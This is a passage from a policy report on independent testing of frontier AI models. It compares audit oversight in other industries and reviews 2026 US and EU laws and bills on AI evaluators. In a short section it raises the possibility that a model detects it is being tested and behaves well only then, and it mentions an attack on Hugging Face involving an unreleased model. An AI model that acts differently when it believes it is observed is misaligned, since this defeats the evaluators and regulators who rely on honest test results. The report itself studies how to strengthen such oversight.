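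Cooling-off periods, which would temporarily bar evaluators' staff from testing a former employer or joining a former client, are harder to adopt than they look. An evaluator can keep a recruit from OpenAI away from OpenAI's models for a year. It has much less power over staff who leave, because California, where METR and most of the leading developers are based, voids nearly all contracts that stop people from taking another job. Binding restrictions on departing staff would probably require a law. In such a small field, good researchers might then avoid evaluators altogether if working at one kept them from joining the companies.

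Shared standards do more to protect independence, because they address the developer's ability to shop around for an evaluator. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for an independent assessment. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, the evaluator needs at least the freedom to put its own questions to the model, and ideally access to the model's internal workings. It also needs enough computing power to explore and enough time to be thorough. It must control the scope and methods of the assessment and the presentation of the results.

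An evaluator that demands these things alone may lose the work to a more accommodating one. If all the respected evaluators refuse to call a test independent without them, a developer can't get that label by switching evaluators. Some evidence suggests that evaluators have this kind of leverage. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. The next day Anthropic announced its new terms, which met at least some of these requests. METR's proposal can't have been the only cause, since METR and Anthropic had been negotiating for some time and the Hugging Face attack had put every developer under pressure.

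METR's work at OpenAI would fall short of AEF-1 on scope and probably on time. But the standard can only be used to record these shortfalls. It doesn't bind developers, or consultancies that never joined the forum. Adan and colleagues also note that it assumes the evaluator already has enough access to be worth assessing.

Some of the remaining problems can be solved only by someone with authority over both the company and the evaluator. At Anthropic, METR can announce that it disagrees with a redaction, but it can't reveal what was redacted, and no third party can read the passage and decide whether it should stay hidden. Evaluators can ask for private interviews, but they can't protect the people they interview from being fired. They also can't make a company answer questions it has excluded. METR's report left out OpenAI's safeguards and response to the attack because their agreement excluded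 both topics, and a standard shared among evaluators could not have forced OpenAI to include them.

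## What other industries show about public checks on private auditors

In many industries a public body already has authority over private auditors, and in a few of them researchers have measured the results. Stein and colleagues, who compared nine industries, recorded who did the auditing but not how well it worked.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence comes from a randomised experiment on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required factories likely to pollute heavily to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollution in the waste water and the boiler chimney, and reports to the factory and the state's pollution control board.

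The rules were strict on paper. The board recertified auditors every two years, capped the number of plants each team could audit, and could decertify anyone who filed a false report. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors presumably did not take all the measurements they reported.

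Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to change these incentives. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, about half of them, chosen at random, came under a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
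- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of readings. They measured the same pollutants in the same places, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the others earned 40,000 or 35,000.

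Near the end, the colleges also checked some plants under the old system, so the researchers could see how honest auditors normally were. The colleges found that 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. The auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit for particles from boiler chimneys, while the colleges found 59% over it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' particle readings fell just below the limit, where a report looks compliant without looking too good.

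The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the drop. Some cheating continued, though. Auditors under the new system reported 39% of particle readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

Average pollution from the plants also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Part of that figure comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the very highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because most of the improvement came from the worst polluters, which risked the harshest penalties if auditors reported honestly. The board threatened closure or cut off the power in more than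 70% of its responses to readings over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of its responses to readings slightly above it.

Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each part of the system contributed, because they introduced the parts as a package and had too few plants to test them separately. They also doubt that the parts would work alone. A plant that can still choose its auditor will look for a lenient one even if officials back-check some readings, and an auditor whose fee doesn't cover the laboratory bill may invent results no matter who assigned the job. The one clue about the separate effects is that reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, but the researchers did not randomise that timing, so something else could have caused the rise.

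The experiment therefore supports the Federation of American Scientists' idea of assigning AI evaluators to developers, but only if it is combined with decent pay for the evaluators and back-checks of their work. The experiment lasted just two years, and the researchers warn that auditors and back-checkers might learn to collude.

### Company accounts after Enron

Financial auditing has the longest record of a public body inspecting private auditors. The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts in partnerships kept off its books. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $52 million from Enron the year before, more than half of it for non-audit work. At that time audit firms reviewed each other, and they could choose their own reviewers (Lillywhite, Lyu and Zamani, 2017, *Literature Review of the PCAOB*). A month after the bankruptcy, Andersen announced that its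 rival Deloitte had reviewed its quality controls and found them sound.

Congress responded in 2002 by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the model for the oversight body that Brundage and colleagues propose. It registers and disciplines auditors, sets their standards, and inspects the largest firms every year and most others every three years. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, so the reform went less far than Gujarat's. But it created a large inspectorate, which by 2015 had 851 staff and spent $250 million a year, most of it from a compulsory fee on listed companies.

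The effect of these inspections is hard to measure, because every American firm that audits listed companies became subject to them. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, found a comparison group abroad, where some governments refused to let American inspectors examine the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Auditors that were open to inspection and those that were not had looked alike before inspections began. Afterward, those open to inspection warned more often that a client might go out of business and reported more serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits.

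The benefits seem to have spread beyond the audits that inspectors could examine. In *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017) found that audits of companies not listed in the United States, across 55 countries, also improved after the PCAOB first inspected the companies' audit firms.

*Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2015) looked at what American auditors did after a critical inspection. Internal controls are a company's safeguards against errors and fraud in its accounts, and an auditor that finds a serious weakness in them must issue an adverse opinion. The study covered almost 14,000 opinions. A firm's chance of giving a client an adverse opinion was 2.0% when inspectors had faulted about 3% of the control audits they examined at the firm, and 5.2% when they had faulted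 about 39%.

DeFond and Lennox found evidence that this increase didn't come from auditors issuing unwarranted adverse opinions to please the inspectors. Companies that had misstated their accounts received more of the adverse opinions, and the largest audit firms charged more afterwards, presumably because they were doing more work. But this evidence is weaker than Gujarat's because the PCAOB doesn't assign inspections or critical reports at random.

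Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, compared companies whose auditors came under inspection at different times. After inspections began, share prices responded almost 20% more strongly to a given surprise in a company's profits, which suggests that investors found the numbers more believable. The researchers, two of whom had held advisory or research posts at the PCAOB, can't separate the effect of inspections from that of penalties or new standards. The result alone also doesn't show whether the added trust was deserved, but the changes in auditors' behaviour found in the other studies suggest that at least some of it was.

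The old system of peer review also had some value. Lillywhite and colleagues cite research in which audit firms whose peer reviews found more weaknesses were more likely to face malpractice claims. They also cite a study in which clients seemed to learn more from peer reviews than from PCAOB reports. Private evaluators who review one another's AI tests might therefore catch some bad work before any public body exists, though Andersen's clean review shows that peer review can fail badly.

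### Leaked lists and ignored warnings

An inspection reveals much less when the auditor knows what inspectors will examine. In 2014 the PCAOB found faults in 46% of the KPMG audits it inspected. According to Debevoise's *KPMG Agrees to $50 Million Settlement for Using Stolen PCAOB Data* (2019), three KPMG partners tried to improve this result, in part by recruiting PCAOB employees who could help them get confidential lists of audits due for inspection. KPMG staff could then tidy up the files for those audits beforehand. The SEC, the federal agency that oversees the PCAOB, alleges in *Six Accountants Charged with Using Leaked Confidential PCAOB Data* that one PCAOB employee leaked inspection plans while looking for a job at KPMG.

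Large audit firms also inspect their own teams' work, and *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort* reports that teams can often predict, without a leak, which audits the firm will pick. They put more effort into those audits and, after a good rating, go back to working as they did before.

The case of BF Borgers, a small audit firm near Denver, was worse because the inspectors had found the problem. They examined 11 of its audits in 2021 and 11 in 2022 and faulted every one, according to Securities Lawyer 101. Meanwhile the firm went from about 72 clients in 2017 to more than 170. The NZ Herald reports that it had the eighth-largest client list of any American audit firm but only ten certified accountants, and that its owner signed more than 140 audit opinions in a year.

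The SEC closed the audit firm BF Borgers in May 2024 and imposed $14 million in penalties. By then, the firm's defective work had gone into more than 1,500 official filings (Debevoise 2024). The inspectors could evidently recognise a bad audit, but the authorities took years to act on their findings. Clients may not have known in time, because the PCAOB often publishes its findings late, according to Bloomberg Law's *BF Borgers Collapse Reveals Uncomfortable Truth About Accounting*.

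The PCAOB may now be losing some of its independence as well. During Trump's second term, the SEC has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, cut its budget and required it to cut staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog reports that inspectors faulted 26% of the audits they examined at the four largest firms in 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. At Ernst & Young, the rate fell from 37% to 5% over the same period.

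Chance is a very unlikely explanation. The firms may have improved, or the board or the SEC may have removed findings at the firms' request. The post leans towards the second explanation but calls this speculation, because the law keeps exchanges between inspectors and firms secret. The PCAOB must by law publish its reports, the kind of protection that CAISI lacks, but outsiders still can't tell whether the 8% reflects better audits or weaker oversight.

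### Boeing as its own inspector

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can't check every part of a new airliner, so it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the work on its behalf. For the Boeing 737 MAX, about 1,500 Boeing employees could act for the FAA, overseen by an FAA office of roughly 45 people. These employees were less independent than an outside auditor would be, since Boeing paid them and decided their promotions. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, about four in ten respondents said they had felt undue pressure.

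The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS that could push the nose down without the pilot's command. Boeing first designed it for rare, high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016 the company extended it to low speeds, let it move the tail about four times as far, and left it relying on one sensor at a time. The FAA officials responsible for pilot training did not know about the change, and they agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

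A faulty sensor reading set off the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018, and all 189 people on board died. That December the FAA's analysts estimated that the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on one. A second crash, in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 157 people.

A shortage of experts explains part of this. Forty-five people could not follow every design change, so they depended on Boeing to point out the important ones. But the shortage doesn't explain the decision in December, when the FAA had a competent warning from its own staff. Delegation seems to have worked well for familiar technology, where officials knew what to ask. Between early 2009 and early 2025, with much the same system in place, no large American passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one person.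 Delegation failed on a new function whose importance officials did not understand, and frontier AI developers add new functions with almost every model.

### Breast implants and announced visits

European law lets private certifiers, called notified bodies, approve medical devices for sale. The manufacturer picks and pays the certifier, while national authorities appoint and supervise certifiers. One certifier, TÜV Rheinland, certified the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants.

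The breast implant maker PIP secretly filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone. Its certifier, TÜV, visited the factory eight times in about ten years, always by appointment, and PIP's staff hid the evidence before each visit. TÜV never tested an implant or looked through the purchasing records, which would have shown what PIP was buying. French officials found the unapproved silicone in 2010, after surgeons had reported unusual numbers of ruptures. By then several hundred thousand women around the world had PIP implants.

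In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that the law had not required certifiers to make surprise visits or test devices unless they had evidence that something was wrong. A French appeal court nevertheless found TÜV negligent in 2021. The public authorities had accredited a competent organisation but let it work by rules that a dishonest manufacturer could easily evade. EU law now requires certifiers to make a surprise visit at least once every five years.

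### Would these checks work on frontier AI?

Public checks worked best where people agreed on what to measure, someone else could repeat the test, and the regulator understood the results. They also needed enough auditors to choose from, and penalties that companies and auditors feared. Frontier AI falls short on most of these conditions.

| Condition | Pollution in Gujarat | American company accounts | Frontier AI |
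|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed measurement | Legal limits for each pollutant | Detailed accounting and auditing standards | Few agreed tests or danger levels |
| Repeatable test | New samples within weeks | Inspectors re-read the auditor's files | Possible if the developer keeps the model and allows access |
| Able regulator | The board, with help from engineering colleges | 851 staff in 2015 | A few small public institutes |
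| Auditors | 42 firms in the first year | Over 2,000 registered in 2015, but four dominate | One or two for some jobs |
| Companies audited | 473 plants | Thousands | About five leading developers |
| Penalties | Closure and loss of electricity | Fines and bans for auditors | Rare and unpredictable |

It is hard to prove an auditor wrong without an agreed measurement. In Gujarat, the limit for particles in boiler emissions was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and the auditor and the back-checker used the same equipment. Nobody has set a comparable limit on how much help an AI system may give with a biological weapon.

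The PCAOB avoids part of this problem. Its inspectors check whether the auditor gathered enough evidence for its opinion, not whether the company's accounts are true. A public body could likewise check whether an AI evaluator used the best known methods of drawing out the model's abilities and read enough of the transcripts, even before anyone agreed on a danger level. Evaluators would often dispute its findings, though. DeFond and Lennox cite interviews in which auditors dismissed inspectors' criticisms as differences of professional judgement, even though financial auditing has had written standards for decades.

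AI tests are in one way easier to repeat than pollution tests. A factory's waste water changes from day to day, but a developer can keep an exact copy of a model, and a second team can run it hundreds of times. But the developer has to cooperate. METR could not rerun the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had shut it down.

A bigger problem is that a model may detect from the task itself that it is probably being tested. Surprise visits work on factories because the staff don't know when the inspector will come. If the model can detect the test, repeating it would help no more than another announced visit to PIP would have.

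The back-checker could instead build a new, more realistic test, perhaps from records of ordinary use. But if the two results differ, the first evaluator can blame the change of test, and officials will find it harder to prove negligence. An oversight body would probably need to repeat original tests to catch careless evaluators and run new ones to catch models that behave well only when the situation looks like a test.

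A regulator can get some of the expertise it lacks from outside institutions. Gujarat's back-checks were done by engineering colleges that were not allowed to audit the plants in the study, so they could not win business from them. Universities or a foreign institute could do the same for AI if they took no money from developers. Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. The PCAOB spent about $153,000 on registration and inspection for each audit it examined in 2015. Even at ten times that price, re-examining 40 AI evaluations a year would cost about $61 million, which is less than UK AISI's annual budget. Finding qualified people would be harder, and the 737 MAX shows the danger of having only a few dozen officials who rely on a company to tell them what is new.

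The shortage of evaluators limits what assignment can achieve. It also makes punishment awkward, because closing an evaluator may leave nobody to replace it. The SEC banned BF Borgers, but KPMG, which had used stolen inspection lists, paid $50 million and stayed in business. Strict oversight can also reduce the number of auditors. Lillywhite and colleagues report that 618 small firms stopped auditing American listed companies between the 2002 reform and the end of 2008, and that studies differ on whether audit quality suffered.

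A few prominent evaluators might behave better than many obscure ones because each has more reputation to lose. Duflo and colleagues take this possibility seriously but think recent American history counts against relying on it. They cite research comparing a credit rating agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

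Having few developers also makes fraud harder to detect. The researchers in Gujarat could detect it statistically because hundreds of readings clustered just below the limit. Five developers releasing a few models a year will never produce enough results to show such a pattern. Officials would have to judge each evaluation on its merits, which requires more expertise than Gujarat's board needed.

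Penalties on evaluators can make their reports more honest, but the reports reduce danger only if someone acts on them. In Gujarat, most of the plants that cut their pollution were ones the board was likely to punish. The FAA had an accurate warning about the 737 MAX and left the aircraft in service. Likewise, better supervision of AI evaluators would do little about a dangerous model unless someone other than its developer could delay the release.

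## How current laws and proposals divide the work

By early December 2026, California and the European Union had laws on outside evaluation of AI, the White House had a voluntary agreement with six companies, and members of Congress had made three substantial legislative proposals. These schemes differ on who tests, who chooses and pays the tester, who sees the results, who checks the tester, and whether anyone except the developer can stop a release.

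### California's voluntary auditors

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing on 9 September 2026. SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set rules for designating independent verification organisations (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). An applicant will have to show that its staff are competent, describe its planned tests and satisfy the agency that it can manage conflicts of interest. The other law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

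Developers don't have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO). A developer that does can pay the market rate, but neither the payment nor its size can depend on the result. This prevents developers from paying a bonus for a pass, but an IVO could still be lenient in the hope of being hired again.

SB 813 lets the agency suspend or end an IVO's designation for reasons such as conflicts of interest, poor records or false statements in an audit report. But the agency may have trouble finding these problems, because the bill doesn't require it to inspect audit files or repeat any tests, and IVOs don't have to send it their audits. They send a yearly report that summarises their standards and methods and lists changes in their funding and governance. Those reports might not show that an IVO had passed an unsafe model.

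The bill started out much closer to Ball's design. The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that the state attorney general would originally have designated private bodies, for three years at a time, to certify models. If a certified model hurt someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Legislators dropped the certificates and the presumption. They later dropped a planned AI safety commission that could have charged IVOs fees to cover the cost of oversight, and the final law has no such fee.

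Under the law as signed, a court can treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence. The agency must also state on its website that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system. These changes make false assurance less likely, since California no longer offers legal protection in return for audits it can barely check. They also remove much of a developer's reason to hire an IVO. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that she saw the laws as a first step towards a system with more required audits.

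On 18 November, California Governor Gavin Newsom recommended requiring independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The state would set the baseline standards and could order a company to shut down a model in an emergency. Gillian Hadfield, co-author of *Regulatory Markets*, was one of the advisers. Newsom had also ordered state agencies to speed up work on SB 813 and AB 1405, so the IVO rules may arrive before 2028.

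### The White House Accord

President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI of all kinds. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes the accord as a single page with four layers of protection: internal controls on models, an internal team to make sure the controls work, an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee that oversees the team and the auditor.

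The Accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding" (Eastland, *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*). The Accord suggests only that turning its recommendations into law may make sense at some point. Under a timetable the White House announced on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to a Reuters story carried by CNA (2026). They will "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by the same January date.

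No public body appears to approve these auditors, whereas Arthur Andersen's accountants needed a state licence to audit Enron. Neither Crowell & Moring's analysis nor the Reuters account of the December announcement mentions any such body. Eastland reports that some of the likely auditors had met CAISI's staff, but a meeting gives CAISI no power to reject them. A company can therefore pick its auditor, pay it and receive its findings through a committee of its own board. If it picked a consultancy that also sold the company's products, no official would be responsible for objecting.

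The signatories will meet regularly to set standards, so the companies being audited will help decide what the audits measure. Crowell & Moring point out that this cooperation could also raise antitrust problems.

Kupor's hope that securities law will give the audits legal force has some merit, because a company could face large penalties if it told investors that its auditor had found no problems when the auditor had found many. But securities law mainly protects investors from being misled. It doesn't ensure that the auditor was competent or require a company to hold back a model that endangers people who aren't shareholders.

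California's rules may come too late to help with the first round of hiring, because the deadline for the IVO criteria falls a year and a day after the Accord's deadline for hiring auditors. The administration had considered something stronger. According to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Bloomberg reported in July that officials were thinking about a watchdog to vet frontier models, based on FINRA, a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under SEC supervision. A body of that kind could have licensed the Accord's auditors and inspected their work.

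Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, objects to the whole approach. He argued in October that there is "too much profit motive" for voluntary safeguards to last, and that a careful company risks falling behind its rivals, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. ARI and other safety and consumer groups had made a similar case in a letter to Senate leaders two weeks before the Accord (ARI, 2026). They asked for compulsory, independent audits under binding government standards. One of the signatories, FAR.AI, tests AI safeguards and might gain business from such a law. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which also wants compulsory audits, told AP that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026).

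### What the European Union can do itself

The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate their most capable general-purpose models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. Developers don't need official approval before release, but under Article 92 the AI Office can run its own evaluation if a developer's documents don't show whether it is obeying the law, or to investigate a risk that could affect the whole Union. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an investigation by alerting the office.

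The outside experts the Commission appoints for this work must be independent of every AI developer, not only the one under investigation. The Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If a company refuses access, the Commission can also fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had these enforcement powers since August 2026.

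The EU gives private evaluators a role through its code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025), which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models and to pass any reports to the AI Office. A developer can skip outside testing if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the developer searches early and can't find a suitable evaluator. The code suggests a public call lasting 20 working days as one way to search. Because so few organisations are qualified, the second exception could apply quite often, although the developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

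The AI Office doesn't license these evaluators, so in that respect the European system is weaker than the American system for auditing company accounts. But if the office doubts a report, it can choose people to test the model again.

| | California's SB 813 | White House Accord | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is outside testing compulsory? | No | No | Only if the AI Office demands it; code signatories also promise it |
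| Who tests? | IVOs | External auditors | Developers, private evaluators and, if it chooses, the AI Office |
| Who chooses and pays the outside tester? | The developer | The developer | The developer for its own evaluators, the Commission for its experts |
| Who sees the results? | The developer; the state sees only the IVO's methods | The company and a committee of its board | The developer and the AI Office |
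| Who checks the tester? | A state agency that can end its designation | No public body | The AI Office, by testing again |
| Who can stop a release? | Only the developer | Only the developer | The developer, or the Commission by restricting or recalling the model |

### Three proposals in Congress

All three federal proposals would go further than California or the Accord. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

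| Proposal | Who tests? | What would the government do? |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | IVOs | License and oversee the IVOs, and block dangerous models, but set no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | IVOs | Decide whether to approve each advanced model before release |
| SAFE AI Act, a draft (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set safety standards, test against them and block models |

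The FRONTIER Act grew out of a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), the draft would have required the largest developers to undergo outside audits twice a year. CAISI would have licensed the auditors. A Washington Examiner opinion article, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, defended using private verifiers instead of paying CAISI to run the tests, on the grounds that the tests "don't exist yet".

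That is a fair reason to want many organisations inventing tests, but a weaker reason to exclude the government, since UK AISI has invented a good number. It also makes the licensing authority's job harder, because the authority would have to judge verifiers' work before anyone had agreed what counts as good work.

The June draft partly addressed this problem. According to the Cato Institute, it would have paid for government experts to check audit results, which makes it the closest of the federal plans to what Brundage and colleagues want. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that some in the industry complained of an "aggressive auditing regime". In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought that as written it would do more harm than good because it would override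 so many state laws.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It gives the licensing job to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. It also lets the Commerce Secretary suspend a company's AI development if there is an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Violations could cost up to $1 million a day each, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Trahan's office. In November, Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would leave stronger state laws alone. Obernolte has not formally joined it.

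The revised plan's main weakness is its lack of binding federal safety standards. Without them, two licensed IVOs could disagree about whether the same model was safe enough and both be within the rules. If developers can also choose their IVO, they have an obvious reason to choose the less demanding one. The under secretary could revoke a licence for careless work, but would find it much harder to punish a lenient judgement.

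The MONITOR Act, which Schiff introduced on 3 December, also relies on IVOs, but it would require developers to get the government's approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say the bill would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. Schiff had earlier praised the idea of "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026).

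The official who grants approval would still depend on evidence from the IVO, a private organisation. Without skilled staff to check that evidence, the official would only be adding government approval to the IVO's conclusion.

Only the SAFE AI Act would have government staff do the testing. They would work inside the companies and test models both before internal use and before release. This goes further than Stein and colleagues recommended, and Leicht considered such an arrangement too intrusive. Under the Act, CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities and require people to keep a meaningful role in developing the models. Hashim and colleagues note that this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

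Such a scheme would need many more testers than CAISI can afford. At the earlier estimate of $250,000 per person, ten evaluators at each of five companies would cost $12.5 million a year, more than the lower figure for CAISI's whole budget. The new testers would also face the same political pressures as CAISI's current staff. The sponsors promise "strong government oversight and due process" in the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Due process would help a company challenge an unfair order, but it wouldn't by itself help a tester whose boss had suppressed a bad result.

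Public testers need outside checks too. Under the June executive order, the NSA's director both sets the threshold for a covered model and decides which models meet it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Iris Liu proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. Their contracts restrict work for other clients, so they don't depend on AI companies for money, and they already have secure buildings and technical staff. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The same centres could check CAISI's work under the SAFE AI Act, although they would be less independent of the Pentagon, which pays for several of them.

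Hashim and colleagues consider timing the biggest problem with the SAFE AI Act. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. A leading company that releases a new model every eight to twelve weeks would release six to ten models in that time. However, a new testing body needs time to hire staff and get them cleared, so a much earlier start might produce little real testing.

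Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down its most powerful AI systems after a serious incident, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It wouldn't set up any testing. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, but the bill probably wouldn't have covered that attack. It applies only to systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing, while the attack began in a test and mostly involved an unreleased model.

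### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

Anthropic's position has shifted over the year. Amodei called for compulsory third-party testing in June. In October, Politico published a draft bill the company had been circulating to lawmakers, which critics thought far too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the bill could make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

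*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay Amodei published in November, calls for a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the leading companies, and would let the government block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. UK AISI's investigation of Mythos 5 took about 12 weeks, so a 12-week wait could allow a study of similar depth to influence what happened next. Amodei opposes a general pause.

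The plan combines outside testing with a government veto, so it is closer to the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts than to the Accord that Amodei signed in September. Whether it is a real public check would depend on who could discipline a lax evaluator.

David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios report. Critics who use the phrase usually mean that established companies want rules they can afford and their smaller rivals can't. Audit fees alone are unlikely to price out smaller companies at the frontier. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. A $1 million audit, the low end of Brundage and colleagues' estimate for their second level, would add less than 1% to that computing cost.

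A power to block models is more open to abuse, because a company can lobby officials to use it against a competitor. The June order against Anthropic made that easy to imagine. Published criteria and a right of appeal would reduce this danger in any of the three federal proposals. But the Accord, which six large companies signed at a lunch Sacks attended, is also vulnerable to capture, since it lets those companies set standards together and hire the people who check them.

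Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation. If he vetoed a bill, overriding the veto would take two-thirds of each house, including about 30 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate even if every Democrat voted for it. The SAFE AI Act, the only one of the three with support from both parties, has one Republican sponsor.
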